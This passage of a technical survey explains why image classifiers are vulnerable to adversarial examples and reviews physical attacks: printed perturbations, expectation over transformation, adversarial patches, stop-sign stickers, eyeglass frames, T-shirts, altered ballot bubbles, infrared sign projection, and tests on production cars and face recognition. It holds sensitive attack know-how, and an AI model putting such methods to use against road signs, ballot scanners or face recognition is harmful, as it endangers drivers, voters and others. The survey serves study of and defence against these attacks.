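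Photographs may not have the distribution that the sphere result assumes. Most possible pictures look like static, and real photographs occupy a small, structured part of the space of possible pictures. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents the sphere result as a warning, but says it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Direct evidence also shows that geometry doesn't force networks to be as fragile as they usually are. The adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues made more ordinary errors than the standard one, yet it kept 70.9% accuracy under the attack that reduced the standard network to zero. If a network with more errors can keep them far enough from most photographs to withstand this attack, a network with fewer errors could too. The standard network was therefore much more fragile than its error rate required.

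### Many features in few directions

A network may also be fragile because it stores too much in too little space. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if each class has its own direction, some of them must overlap. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks call this superposition. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

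aⱼ + sum over all other features i of aᵢ · (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where a is how strongly a feature is present and vⱼ · vᵢ is the overlap between two directions. In a normal photograph few features are active, and the unwanted sum stays small. An attacker can activate many at once. Fifty features with an overlap of 0.1, each raised by 0.2, add 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as much as if feature j were fully present.

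Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, storing more features than a network has dimensions, makes networks vulnerable to attack. They used small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 numbers. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features the networks packed in and the more vulnerable they generally became. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In a full-sized ResNet18, the researchers could neither measure superposition directly nor change it, so they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split the ResNet's internal activity into separate features. The autoencoder reconstructed the activity of robustly trained versions with smaller errors, which suggests that their features overlap less. The PGD attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from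 126 to 351, but the FGSM attack raised it only to 128, so not every attack activates many extra features there.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on a small network using only the overlaps between its features. The perturbations that projected gradient descent (PGD) found pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all classes at right angles, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Whether attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on whether the networks arranged their features alike. The transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the structure of the data forced the networks into the same arrangement.

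The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common network design, on CIFAR-10 and reduced the number of dimensions in the last layer before the class scores. With two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps predicted well which other classes an attack would disturb (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. The two-dimensional layer also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 58.7%, so few people would use the network that best fits the theory. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but do not conclude that it is necessary.

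### Do the same changes influence people?

If perturbations contain real information about the wrong class, people might respond to them too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found that perturbations influenced people's choices between two classes, such as cat and dog. They showed 38 people photographs for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns of 20 milliseconds each. The perturbations were made to fool ten networks at once and could change each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255, which is large enough to see. As a control, some pictures had the same perturbation upside down.

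*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same budget, the same number of participants and several of the same researchers, so it is hardly an independent replication. Error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down control (95% confidence interval; Cohen's d = 0.66, or about two thirds of a standard deviation). Part of the increase may have occurred because the perturbation hid useful detail. With unlimited time, people still made more errors on the altered cats and dogs, 13.5% against 8.9%.

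Three further experiments avoided that problem. In each, nearly 400 people saw two versions of one photograph, with no time limit. The perturbation budgets ranged from 2 to 16. In the last experiment, the researchers pushed the two versions towards different wrong classes and asked which looked more like, for instance, a cat, so hidden detail would not favour either answer. People's choices matched the networks' outputs more often than expected by chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two.

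The effect is far weaker in people than in machines. People picked the version designed to score higher with the networks in roughly 53 to 57 of 100 trials, where guessing would give 50. When simply asked what the picture shows, people nearly always name the original object, whereas a network's label changes with the perturbation.

Studies with more obvious alterations disagree about whether people can tell how a machine will label an image. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could reliably predict the labels machines gave to many kinds of adversarial image. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance once they controlled which images and answers people saw. They attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial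 cues such as colour.

### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Photographs can contain useful but fragile patterns, a network can store them in overlapping directions, and near-linear arithmetic can let small changes to them add up. Overfitting can add weaknesses specific to one network. The geometric argument conflicts with the others only in its strongest form, which says that no classifier of photographs could be much harder to mislead. Researchers would have to measure how concentrated real photographs are to settle whether this is true.

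The main open dispute is whether the fragility comes from the data or from how networks store features. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature fragile because of how it varies across photographs. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what its direction overlaps with. An experiment could test this by reducing superposition in a full-sized classifier without changing its training data or the features it uses. Storage would be the main cause if attacks then had to change images much more to succeed, and the data would be the main cause if they worked as before. Gorton and Lewis had no method for reducing superposition this way in a real network.

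A test with people would be easier to run. If perturbations influence people because they contain real features of the wrong class, Nakkiran's non-transferring examples should not bias people's choices under the same limit on perturbation size. If they biased those choices just as much, that explanation would be wrong.

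## How does an attack survive being printed, worn and photographed?

The attacks described so far set exact pixel values in an image file. Someone trying to fool a camera on a street or at a door can usually change only what is in front of the lens. If the attacker prints a pattern, the printer reproduces it imperfectly, the light and viewing angle change how it looks, and the camera adds blur and noise before the image reaches the classifier.

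Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether small perturbations survive being printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, printed them on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a hand-held phone in normal indoor light. Software then used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and crop out the pictures. These conditions favoured the attacker, because the camera pointed almost straight at the page and the classifier received only the cropped pictures, but the researchers did not try to adapt the perturbations to the printer or the camera.

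The table shows how many pictures the network labelled correctly when the perturbation budget was 16 out of 255. Each row comes from 102 randomly chosen pictures, minus a few whose photos the software could not straighten.

| Attack | Altered files | Photos of altered prints | Photos of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Repeated steps away from the correct label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
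| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that was most effective on image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues measured the destruction rate, which is the share of the pictures that fooled the network as files but were classified correctly in the photograph. It was 12.5% for FGSM, 40.4% for repeated steps away from the correct label and 72.2% for steps towards the least likely one. The researchers suggest that repeated steps find subtle combinations of pixel values that a small disturbance can break.

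A second trial supports this. The researchers used only pictures that the network had mislabelled with at least 80% confidence when given the digital files, expecting these attacks to survive better. The FGSM attacks did, and the network labelled only 5.1% of the photographs correctly. When the attack moved in steps towards the least likely label, the network labelled 87.5% correctly. Extra confidence had helped Carlini and Wagner transfer an attack from one network to another, but it did not reliably predict which attacks would survive being printed and photographed with a phone.

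### What each disturbance does

Kurakin and colleagues separated the effects by applying one disturbance at a time to 1,000 pictures on a computer. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples from FGSM and from repeated steps away from the correct label, and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the examples made with repeated steps.

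Blur weakens an attack much more than brightening does. Suppose an attacker raises one pixel value by 8 and lowers its neighbour by 8. If the whole picture gets 10 steps brighter, the changes become +18 and +2, which still differ by 16. If blur replaces both values with their average, the attacker's two changes cancel.

Distance has much the same effect as blur, because each camera pixel covers a larger part of the pattern. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) uses drone images in which each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres on the ground. A decal 2 metres wide, designed as a grid of 256 by 256 coloured squares, is about 36 pixels across in these images. Each pixel averages a block of about seven by seven squares, so finer detail never reaches the classifier.

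Photographing the pattern at an angle squeezes it in one direction and can shift every part of it to a different pixel. Printers add colour errors because they cannproduce every colour a screen can. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a 2024 paper, repeated the 2016 set-up with a newer phone and found that distortion from printing was the major obstacle. Its attack calculated the loss from the network's output on the photographed print instead of the file. With budgets of 2 to 16, this reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, although the same pictures were weak attacks as files. The experiment shows that nearly invisible printed attacks are possible, but it used only six images, too few to estimate reliably how often they would work.

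### Averaging over many views

An attacker cannot know in advance how far away the camera will be or how the light will fall. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the uncertainty into the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for an altered picture x′ that makes the following as large as possible:

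average over t of log P(wanted label | t(x′)) − λ · average over t of d(t(x′), t(x))

Here x is the original picture and t is a random transformation, such as a 10-degree turn and slightly dimmer light. P is the network's score for the label the attacker wants. The function d measures how different the original and altered pictures look after the same transformation, using a colour system designed to match human perception, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the attack.

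Suppose an object can face the camera in only two ways, and the attacker is choosing between two patterns. Pattern A gets a score of 0.99 for the target label from the front and 0.01 from the side. Pattern B gets 0.6 from both. The average logarithm of the scores is about −2.3 for A and −0.5 for B, so EOT selects B, although an attack designed for the front view would select A. The logarithm heavily penalises a pattern that fails badly in any one view.

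There are too many transformations to try them all, so at each step the program draws a random sample. It calculates the gradient through each sampled transformation, then changes the pattern along the average gradient, using PGD as before.

For a solid object, the attacker controls the colours on its surface and t includes drawing the object from a random direction. This sounds hard to calculate a slope for, but with the pose and lighting fixed, each pixel in the drawing is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant:

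t(x) = Mx + b

The table of weights M records which parts of the surface appear in which pixel, so the program can trace gradients from any pixel back to the surface. It recalculates M and b for each new pose.

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT in simulation against Inception v3. They made 1,000 two-dimensional images, each with a randomly chosen target label, and the network gave that label in 96.4% of random views. For 200 combinations of a simulated object and a target label, the average was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, so the attack worked far less well for some combinations than for others.

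Researchers 3D-printed a turtle coloured to make Inception v3 label it "rifle" and a baseball coloured to make it answer "espresso", then took 100 photographs of each while walking around them. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and recognised a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31, and recognised a baseball in 10. It had labelled prints with ordinary colours correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were similar to the intended one. For example, the turtle's second most common label was "revolver".

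The 3D printer reproduced colours badly, and its errors varied between prints. The researchers overcame this without an exact model of the printer by including random colour errors among the transformations. But a wider range of views and conditions requires a larger change to the surface, and some of the altered objects look odd. The method also is not guaranteed to work in conditions outside the chosen range. The attackers had the network's weights and made only two objects, so the 82% figure applies only to one turtle and one network.

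### A patch that works in any scene

The turtle's colours work only on that turtle. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used EOT to design an adversarial patch that could lie beside any object. The program looks for the patch p that maximises

average over x, l and t of log P(wanted label | picture x with patch p at position l, transformed by t)

Because the average covers many training pictures, the patch cannot depend on any one background. An attacker can design it without seeing the scene, and others can print and use it.

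In the best-known demonstration, the ImageNet network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put their printed sticker on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. To measure success more systematically, they digitally inserted patches of various sizes at random positions in 400 test photographs. A patch optimised on four networks also worked against a fifth, and it did much better than a photograph of a real toaster of the same size. However, it had to be considerably larger than a patch made for one known picture and position.

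In a harder test with a separate phone app, the printed patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the image. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not restricted the patch to colours that print well. The evidence for printed patches is therefore much weaker than the evidence for patches inserted digitally into images.

The researchers think the patch works because a classifier gives only one label per picture. A photograph may contain several objects, so the network has to learn which stands out most, and the patch can stand out more than any real object. They expected an object detector to report a toaster where the patch lay and still identify the other objects. If they are right, hiding an object from a detector requires a patch designed for that purpose.

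### Stickers on a stop sign

A road sign adds another restriction, because the attacker can change its surface but not the street behind it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used a mask to confine the perturbation to chosen areas of the sign, some shaped like ordinary graffiti. They averaged the loss over both computer-made variations and real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, because simulation alone may miss some physical effects.

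Their calculation also includes a non-printability score, which penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. The program multiplies together each colour's distances from all the printable colours, then adds up the products for the whole pattern. A colour that exactly matches a printable one adds no penalty, because one of its distances is zero, and a colour far from all of them adds a large penalty.

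The researchers trained two small sign classifiers, one on American signs (91% accuracy on unaltered images) and one on German signs with American stop signs substituted (95.7%). In the laboratory tests, they photographed each altered stop sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. In the drive-by tests, they filmed each sign with a phone mounted on a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images misclassified as the chosen speed limit sign.

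| Alteration | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern on a poster covering the sign | American | 100% (15 of 15) | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% (10 of 15) | not tested |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American | 100% (15 of 15) | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German | 80% (12 of 15) | 87.5% |

The laboratory figures come from few photographs, and some attacks succeeded only narrowly. For example, at 5 feet and 45 degrees, the American classifier gave the sign with abstract stickers a score of 37% for "speed limit 45" and 31% for "stop". In the drive-by tests, every unaltered sign received the right label, so the camera's movement did not cause the errors. Eykholt and colleagues note that a vehicle would probably take a majority vote over several frames. An attack that works on 85% of frames would usually still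 succeed.

But the researchers cropped each image by hand before classifying it, so neither classifier had to find the sign in the street. With a partly random crop that kept most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. Counting any wrong label, the American classifier erred in 90% of cases and the German one in 100%.

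An object detector, which must first locate the sign, may not be fooled. A reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), tested the posters and stickers on two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Eykholt and colleagues answered that they had attacked classifiers, not detectors, and that an improved version of their method fooled YOLO. The two results are compatible because a detector that resists a pattern optimised for a cropped sign might still be fooled by one optimised against that detector.

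They also tried the method on household objects. Inception v3 classified a microwave with a sticker on it as a "phone" in 9 of 10 photographs, and a coffee mug with a sticker on it as a "cash machine" in 10 of 14. The attack on the mug failed mostly at the greater distances, where the sticker took up fewer pixels.

### Glasses, patches and T-shirts

Faces and bodies move in ways that road signs do not. Sharif and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty in 2016 by printing an adversarial pattern on eyeglass frames, which stay in the same place on the face and do not look suspicious. The frames covered about 6% of a 224-by-224-pixel face image, or roughly 3,000 pixels, according to *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025). The attacker could change those pixels as much as the printer allowed, but no others.

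The attacker designed the frames by collecting several photographs of the intended wearer and searching for one pattern that worked on all of them. The pattern has to lower the system's score for the wearer to evade recognition, or raise a chosen person's score above everyone else's to impersonate them. The frames achieved both, and Brown and colleagues note that the attacker could design them to impersonate any person.

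Each pair of glasses was custom-made for one face, however, so a stranger could not simply buy a pair and use it. Athalye and colleagues describe the test pictures as head-on portraits from a single viewpoint, and Eykholt and colleagues add that distance and lighting varied little. The experiment therefore resembles someone posing at a door or a passport gate more than someone walking past a street camera. The attack also used the loss of a classifier that scores each person on a fixed list. Other systems compare a face with stored templates and apply a threshold, so an attacker must instead move the disguised face close enough to a particular template or far enough from it.

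Hiding a whole person from a detector is different again, because every overlapping box has to score below the decision threshold. Shrestha and colleagues hide vehicles with a loss that counts only the scores still above a threshold. In simplified form it is

average over the vehicle's pixels of max(score for "vehicle" − threshold, 0)

A pixel already below the threshold adds nothing to the loss, so the program works only on lowering the scores of pixels still above it. With a threshold of 0.3 and three pixels scoring 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the loss is (0.6 + 0.1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.23. The same method applies to people if the scores are for "person".

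Thys and colleagues printed a flat patch that hid people from a detector in images taken at ground level. Xu and colleagues moved the attack to T-shirts, where the pattern folds as the wearer moves. Turning or shrinking a flat patch shifts all its points by the same rule, but a crease can bring two distant parts of the pattern together while hiding the area between them. Xu and colleagues therefore modelled how the cloth deforms and designed the pattern to work despite those changes, which amounts to adding creases to the transformations in EOT.

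A success rate for adversarial clothing or a held patch means little without a control, because a board held in front of the chest also covers part of the body, and a busy shirt might confuse a detector even without an adversarial pattern. Shrestha and colleagues compared each of their vehicle decals with another of the same size and found that most of the apparent success against detectors came from simply having an object there. The same comparison for people would need to keep the wearer, pose and lighting the same and use a different pattern of equal size.

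### What a ballot printer leaves of an attack

Election scanners offer an unusually clear test of whether an attack survives printing, because the task has only two classes. A program classifies a small greyscale image of a ballot bubble as filled or empty. Mahmood and colleagues considered a dishonest or hacked print shop that adds a faint pattern to empty bubbles so that the program counts them as filled. None of the classifiers they tested is known to run in a real election. Their attacks used full access to the classifiers' weights, which they consider realistic because American guidelines call for vendors to publish how their machines interpret marks.

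The researchers printed the bubbles on an ordinary laser printer and scanned them again. The printer had only black toner, so it imitated grey with patterns of tiny dots (dithering). This reduced accuracy even on unaltered pictures from over 99% to under 90%, until the researchers put a noise-removing program in front of the classifiers. The table shows the share of 500 empty bubbles that each of three classifiers still read as empty, at different perturbation budgets out of 255.

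| Classifier | Version | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | File | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Printed and scanned | 98.4% | 22.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small convolutional network | File | 100% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Printed and scanned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | File | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Printed and scanned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.2% |

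The researchers judged a budget of 16 unnoticeable on paper. At that budget, every attack in the table succeeded completely on files, but only the one on the support vector machine survived printing. The support vector machine is a simple linear classifier with one weight per pixel, like the earlier cat and dog example. CaiT, a much larger network, was also very vulnerable on paper, so simplicity alone does not explain the difference. A classifier's weakness on files also did not predict its weakness on paper. The attack did not account for the noise-removing program, and one that did might break more of the classifiers.

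In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks would survive printing better under a different kind of limit on the changes to an image. They printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial ballot bubbles, made with six attacks against four classifiers. The best attacks on the digital files capped either the change to each pixel or the sum of the squared changes, but after printing and scanning, the best ones capped the sum of the absolute changes or, for some classifiers, the sum of the squares.

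If the absolute changes to an image can total at most 100 steps, an attacker can change a hundred pixels by one step each or one pixel by a hundred steps. A cap of one step per pixel rules out the single large change. Dithering may explain why the freedom to make large changes helps an attack survive printing, since a faint grey can disappear among a printer's dots more easily than a few dark specks can. Whatever the cause, someone who tested only digital files would have prepared for the wrong attack.

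Even a modest success rate could matter in a close election. Kamal and colleagues calculate how many ballots the attacker would have to alter. Leaving random variation aside, their result comes to

share of ballots to alter = Δ / (1 + Δ − b)

where b is the share of voters choosing the rightful winner and Δ is that candidate's lead. If 45% choose the winner, 43% the loser and 12% leave the race blank, the attacker must alter 0.02 / 0.57, or about 3.5% of ballots. This assumes that the scanner misreads every altered bubble and that officials discard ballots which then seem to contain two votes. If the scanner returns such ballots and voters correct them, the attacker gains only from the 12% who left the race blank, and would have to alter about 17% of all ballots. An attack that fools the scanner half the time would need twice as many in either case.

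### A pattern in infrared light

People can see stickers and printed shirts, but many camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues used this sensitivity to attack traffic sign recognition by projecting an infrared pattern onto the sign (*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented at a security conference in February 2026).

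Infrared light gives the attacker less control than printing does, because it affects mainly the red values in the picture and has less influence in brighter surroundings. The projection also cannot target individual pixels precisely, so the program optimises larger blocks. As in EOT, it tests each pattern under variations in brightness, alignment and viewpoint. This is a black-box attack because the program needs only the confidence scores that the classifier returns.

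Zimmer and colleagues tested their attack in various lighting conditions, at different distances and angles, and with the camera in a vehicle travelling at up to 30 kilometres per hour. The highest success rate they report is 100%. Earlier infrared attacks with lasers could only make a classifier give some wrong label, while theirs let the attacker choose the label. The equipment cost less than 50 US dollars, compared with tens of thousands for an infrared projector.

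The attack works only if the camera has no infrared filter and the vehicle relies on vision alone. A filter would block the pattern before it reached the sensor. The researchers argue that many car makers leave it out because it adds cost and worsens the picture in low light. They also developed a program to detect infrared patterns on signs. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, was 99%.

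### Choosing from the colours a printer can make

Most designers of printed attacks take their printable colours from a standard list. In September 2026, Shrestha and colleagues instead printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and limited their patches to the colours their printer produced. The patches were decals for vehicle roofs, meant to keep programs that analyse aerial pictures from recognising the vehicle. They compared this approach with a patch that could use an even spread of digital colours, keeping all other recorded settings the same.

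Limiting a patch to fewer, printable colours did not always weaken the attack in simulation. The printable patch did better than the one with digital colours against three of six programs that label every pixel from a fixed list of classes, by 12 percentage points in the case of DeepLabv3-R101. The digital-colour patch did better against two of four object detectors and against a program that takes its class as a text description. Neither patch had much effect on any detector, and the best result was 2.6 percentage points above the control of equal size.

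The researchers then made eleven more patches to find out why the colours mattered. Varying the number of colours between 3 and 32 made no consistent difference, and patches with strong colours worked no better than patches with the same number of muted ones. But when the sets of colours matched in number, lightness and strength, and differed only in hue, success rates ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. The particular hues available are therefore what matters, and a general rule such as "use fewer and duller colours" would overlook them.

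Their test with printed decals found no sign that the attack worked outside the simulation, but the test was too small to rule it out. The results were compatible with any success rate up to 13.3%, which includes the 12.1% that the simulation had predicted. Shrestha and colleagues cite two other groups that found printed patches much less effective in aerial photographs than on a computer, and one that reported a working attack with patches on and around real cars.

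## Do the attacks work on products people use?

Researchers ran most of the tests described so far on networks they had trained or downloaded. The makers of cars and face recognition services keep their networks' weights secret, so anyone attacking a product usually has to design the pattern on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the product. Each product also has its own way of preparing images before classifying them and its own rules about when to report a result. Many laboratory attacks fail under these conditions, although a few work very reliably.

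### Hiding signs from four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested hiding attacks on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024 (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024). Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they name five models without saying which four they tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that had transferred between detectors in physical tests: a later version of Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers, *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They designed each attack on each of two substitute detectors and tried it on every type of sign that a car could read. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits and one read both, which made five functions and 30 combinations of attack,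 detector and function (3 × 2 × 5). The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a parking structure in bright sun.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that hid the sign from a car |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

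Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The other four patterns tried on that car's stop-sign function never worked. The attack with the highest published success rate had fooled an unnamed production car in its own paper, but it fooled none of these four cars.

The two averages measure slightly different things. The original papers mostly reported the share of video frames in which a detector missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues recorded whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. Three runs are also too few to reliably detect an attack that works only some of the time. An attack that succeeds half the time will fail all three runs in one case out of eight.

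Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by all five brands, and for four of those brands they tested only one model.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues also found a design feature that makes signs harder to hide. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the hidden sign every time. The researchers call this spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has passed that position, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds.

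A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. An appearing attack has to work only once. If an attack works with probability p at each of m moments, and the moments are independent, the chances of success over a whole pass are

hiding: pᵐ

appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

The metrics Wang and colleagues propose reduce to these two formulas when the attack works equally well at every distance. The number of moments is m = d / (v · t), where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the shortest time it needs to memorise a sign. The table compares a strong hiding attack with a weak appearing attack.

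| Detection moments | Hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each | Appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 45 | 1% | 99% |

The experiment showed that one second is long enough to memorise a sign, but not whether less time would do, so the number of moments a real car has is uncertain. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. It has about two moments if memorising a sign takes a full second, and about 45 if it takes a single frame from a camera that takes 20 pictures a second. To have twenty moments, the car would need to memorise a sign in about a ninth of a second. With five moments or fewer, the strong hiding attack still does better than the weak appearing attack.

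The formulas also exaggerate the effect if the moments are not independent. A shadow or an awkward angle can last for several moments. If one such condition determined the result of the whole pass, the success rates would stay at 90% and 10%.

Measurements on academic detectors show how much the distances matter. The attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* hid a stop sign in 47.5% of frames on average but only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Wang and colleagues calculate that it would succeed in about 5% of passes. The hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* worked in 87.1% of frames and its appearing attack in roughly a third as many, but the calculated success rates over a whole pass are 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing.

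Memory does not fully explain why so few attacks worked on the cars. The one car without it resisted all six patterns, and the one car the researchers fooled had it. The low speed may also have helped the cars resist. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, which gives it far more chances to detect the sign than it would have at normal road speed. The two successful patterns must have hidden the stop sign almost continuously. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, which would make it easier to hide a sign, but they could not inspect it.

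### Making a car report a sign that is not there

Two of the same researchers later helped test an appearing attack on production cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like logos or street art but which a detector identifies as a road sign. They printed the posters 60 centimetres square and drove two cars from leading brands past them, ten times for each arrangement, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each drive, the team moved the car away and made sure the sign had cleared from its memory.

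The cars displayed the false sign, a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" warning, in 97% of the drives. This fits the prediction that appearing attacks have the advantage, but it does not show that memory is why the attacks worked. On the researchers' own detector, the speed limit poster had already worked in nearly every frame, so it would probably fool a car without memory too.

Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people about the pictures. When shown one of the attack designs, 21% thought it contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the design was likely to appear in daily life, so many people might find such a poster odd even if they did not mistake it for a sign.

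The tests on production cars recorded only what the displays showed. The evidence that a false sign could make a car brake comes from a simulator, where a false stop sign stopped the vehicle in all ten trials.

### Two tests on older cars

Earlier tests tried to make a car misread a speed limit rather than miss it. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) generated about 1,500 altered signs. They showed these on a television at various angles, photographed them, and kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier from more than 90% of the viewpoints. They then chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove an unnamed production car past them at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour.

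About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did fooled it on almost every lap. The signs had been carefully selected, so this rate is a poor guide to how often an altered sign would work without such selection. The rate also depends on what counted as success. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as a success if the recognition system froze for about a minute, and as a failure if the system ignored the sign, which would have been a success in a hiding attack.

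The other test ended up needing no optimised pattern. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the security company's experiments on a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, which used a camera system with Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. Four stickers designed to fool the researchers' own classifier made the car read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers until only a strip of black tape about two inches long was left, extending the middle bar of the 3, and the car still displayed 85.

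One of the cars could also use the sign to set its cruise control. It began to accelerate towards 85 mph only after the driver switched on this feature by double-tapping a lever, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

The result applies to an old generation of hardware. Tesla stopped using Mobileye systems in 2016, according to Fortune (2020). McAfee tried the tape on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera and did not get the same error, although it calls this testing "very limited". Morgulis and colleagues do not name the car they tested, so their test cannot show whether newer hardware is more resistant. The tests on the four cars from 2023 and 2024 cannot show this either, because hiding a sign is a different task from changing its number.

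A map could help a car reject a false sign. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that one company responded to McAfee's findings by saying autonomous vehicles would combine the camera with crowd-sourced maps and other data. Ordinary cars may not have this protection yet. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the function used anything but the camera.

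### Commercial face recognition

Some people slightly alter their photographs before posting them to stop face recognition services from identifying them. Researchers have reported success rates above 90% for these dodging attacks against models the attacker has not seen. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) argue in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* that most of these figures come from unrealistic tests, which shrink the whole photograph to the network's input size. A typical product instead finds the face and five points on it, then rotates, scales and crops the picture to put those points in standard positions.

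They tested the same 1,000 altered photographs with both procedures. A standard attack with a budget of 16 out of 255 succeeded on 54.8% of them in the usual laboratory test and on 24.4% after alignment. On three newer networks, its average success rate fell from 40.9% to 1.9%.

Cropping away altered pixels caused less than half of the loss. Alignment also makes the face about 1.28 times larger in the final picture, so the program samples the perturbation at different points from those the attacker planned for, which can ruin a finely detailed pattern. On one network, moving the sampling points by half a pixel of the final picture reduced the success rate from 66% to 10.5%.

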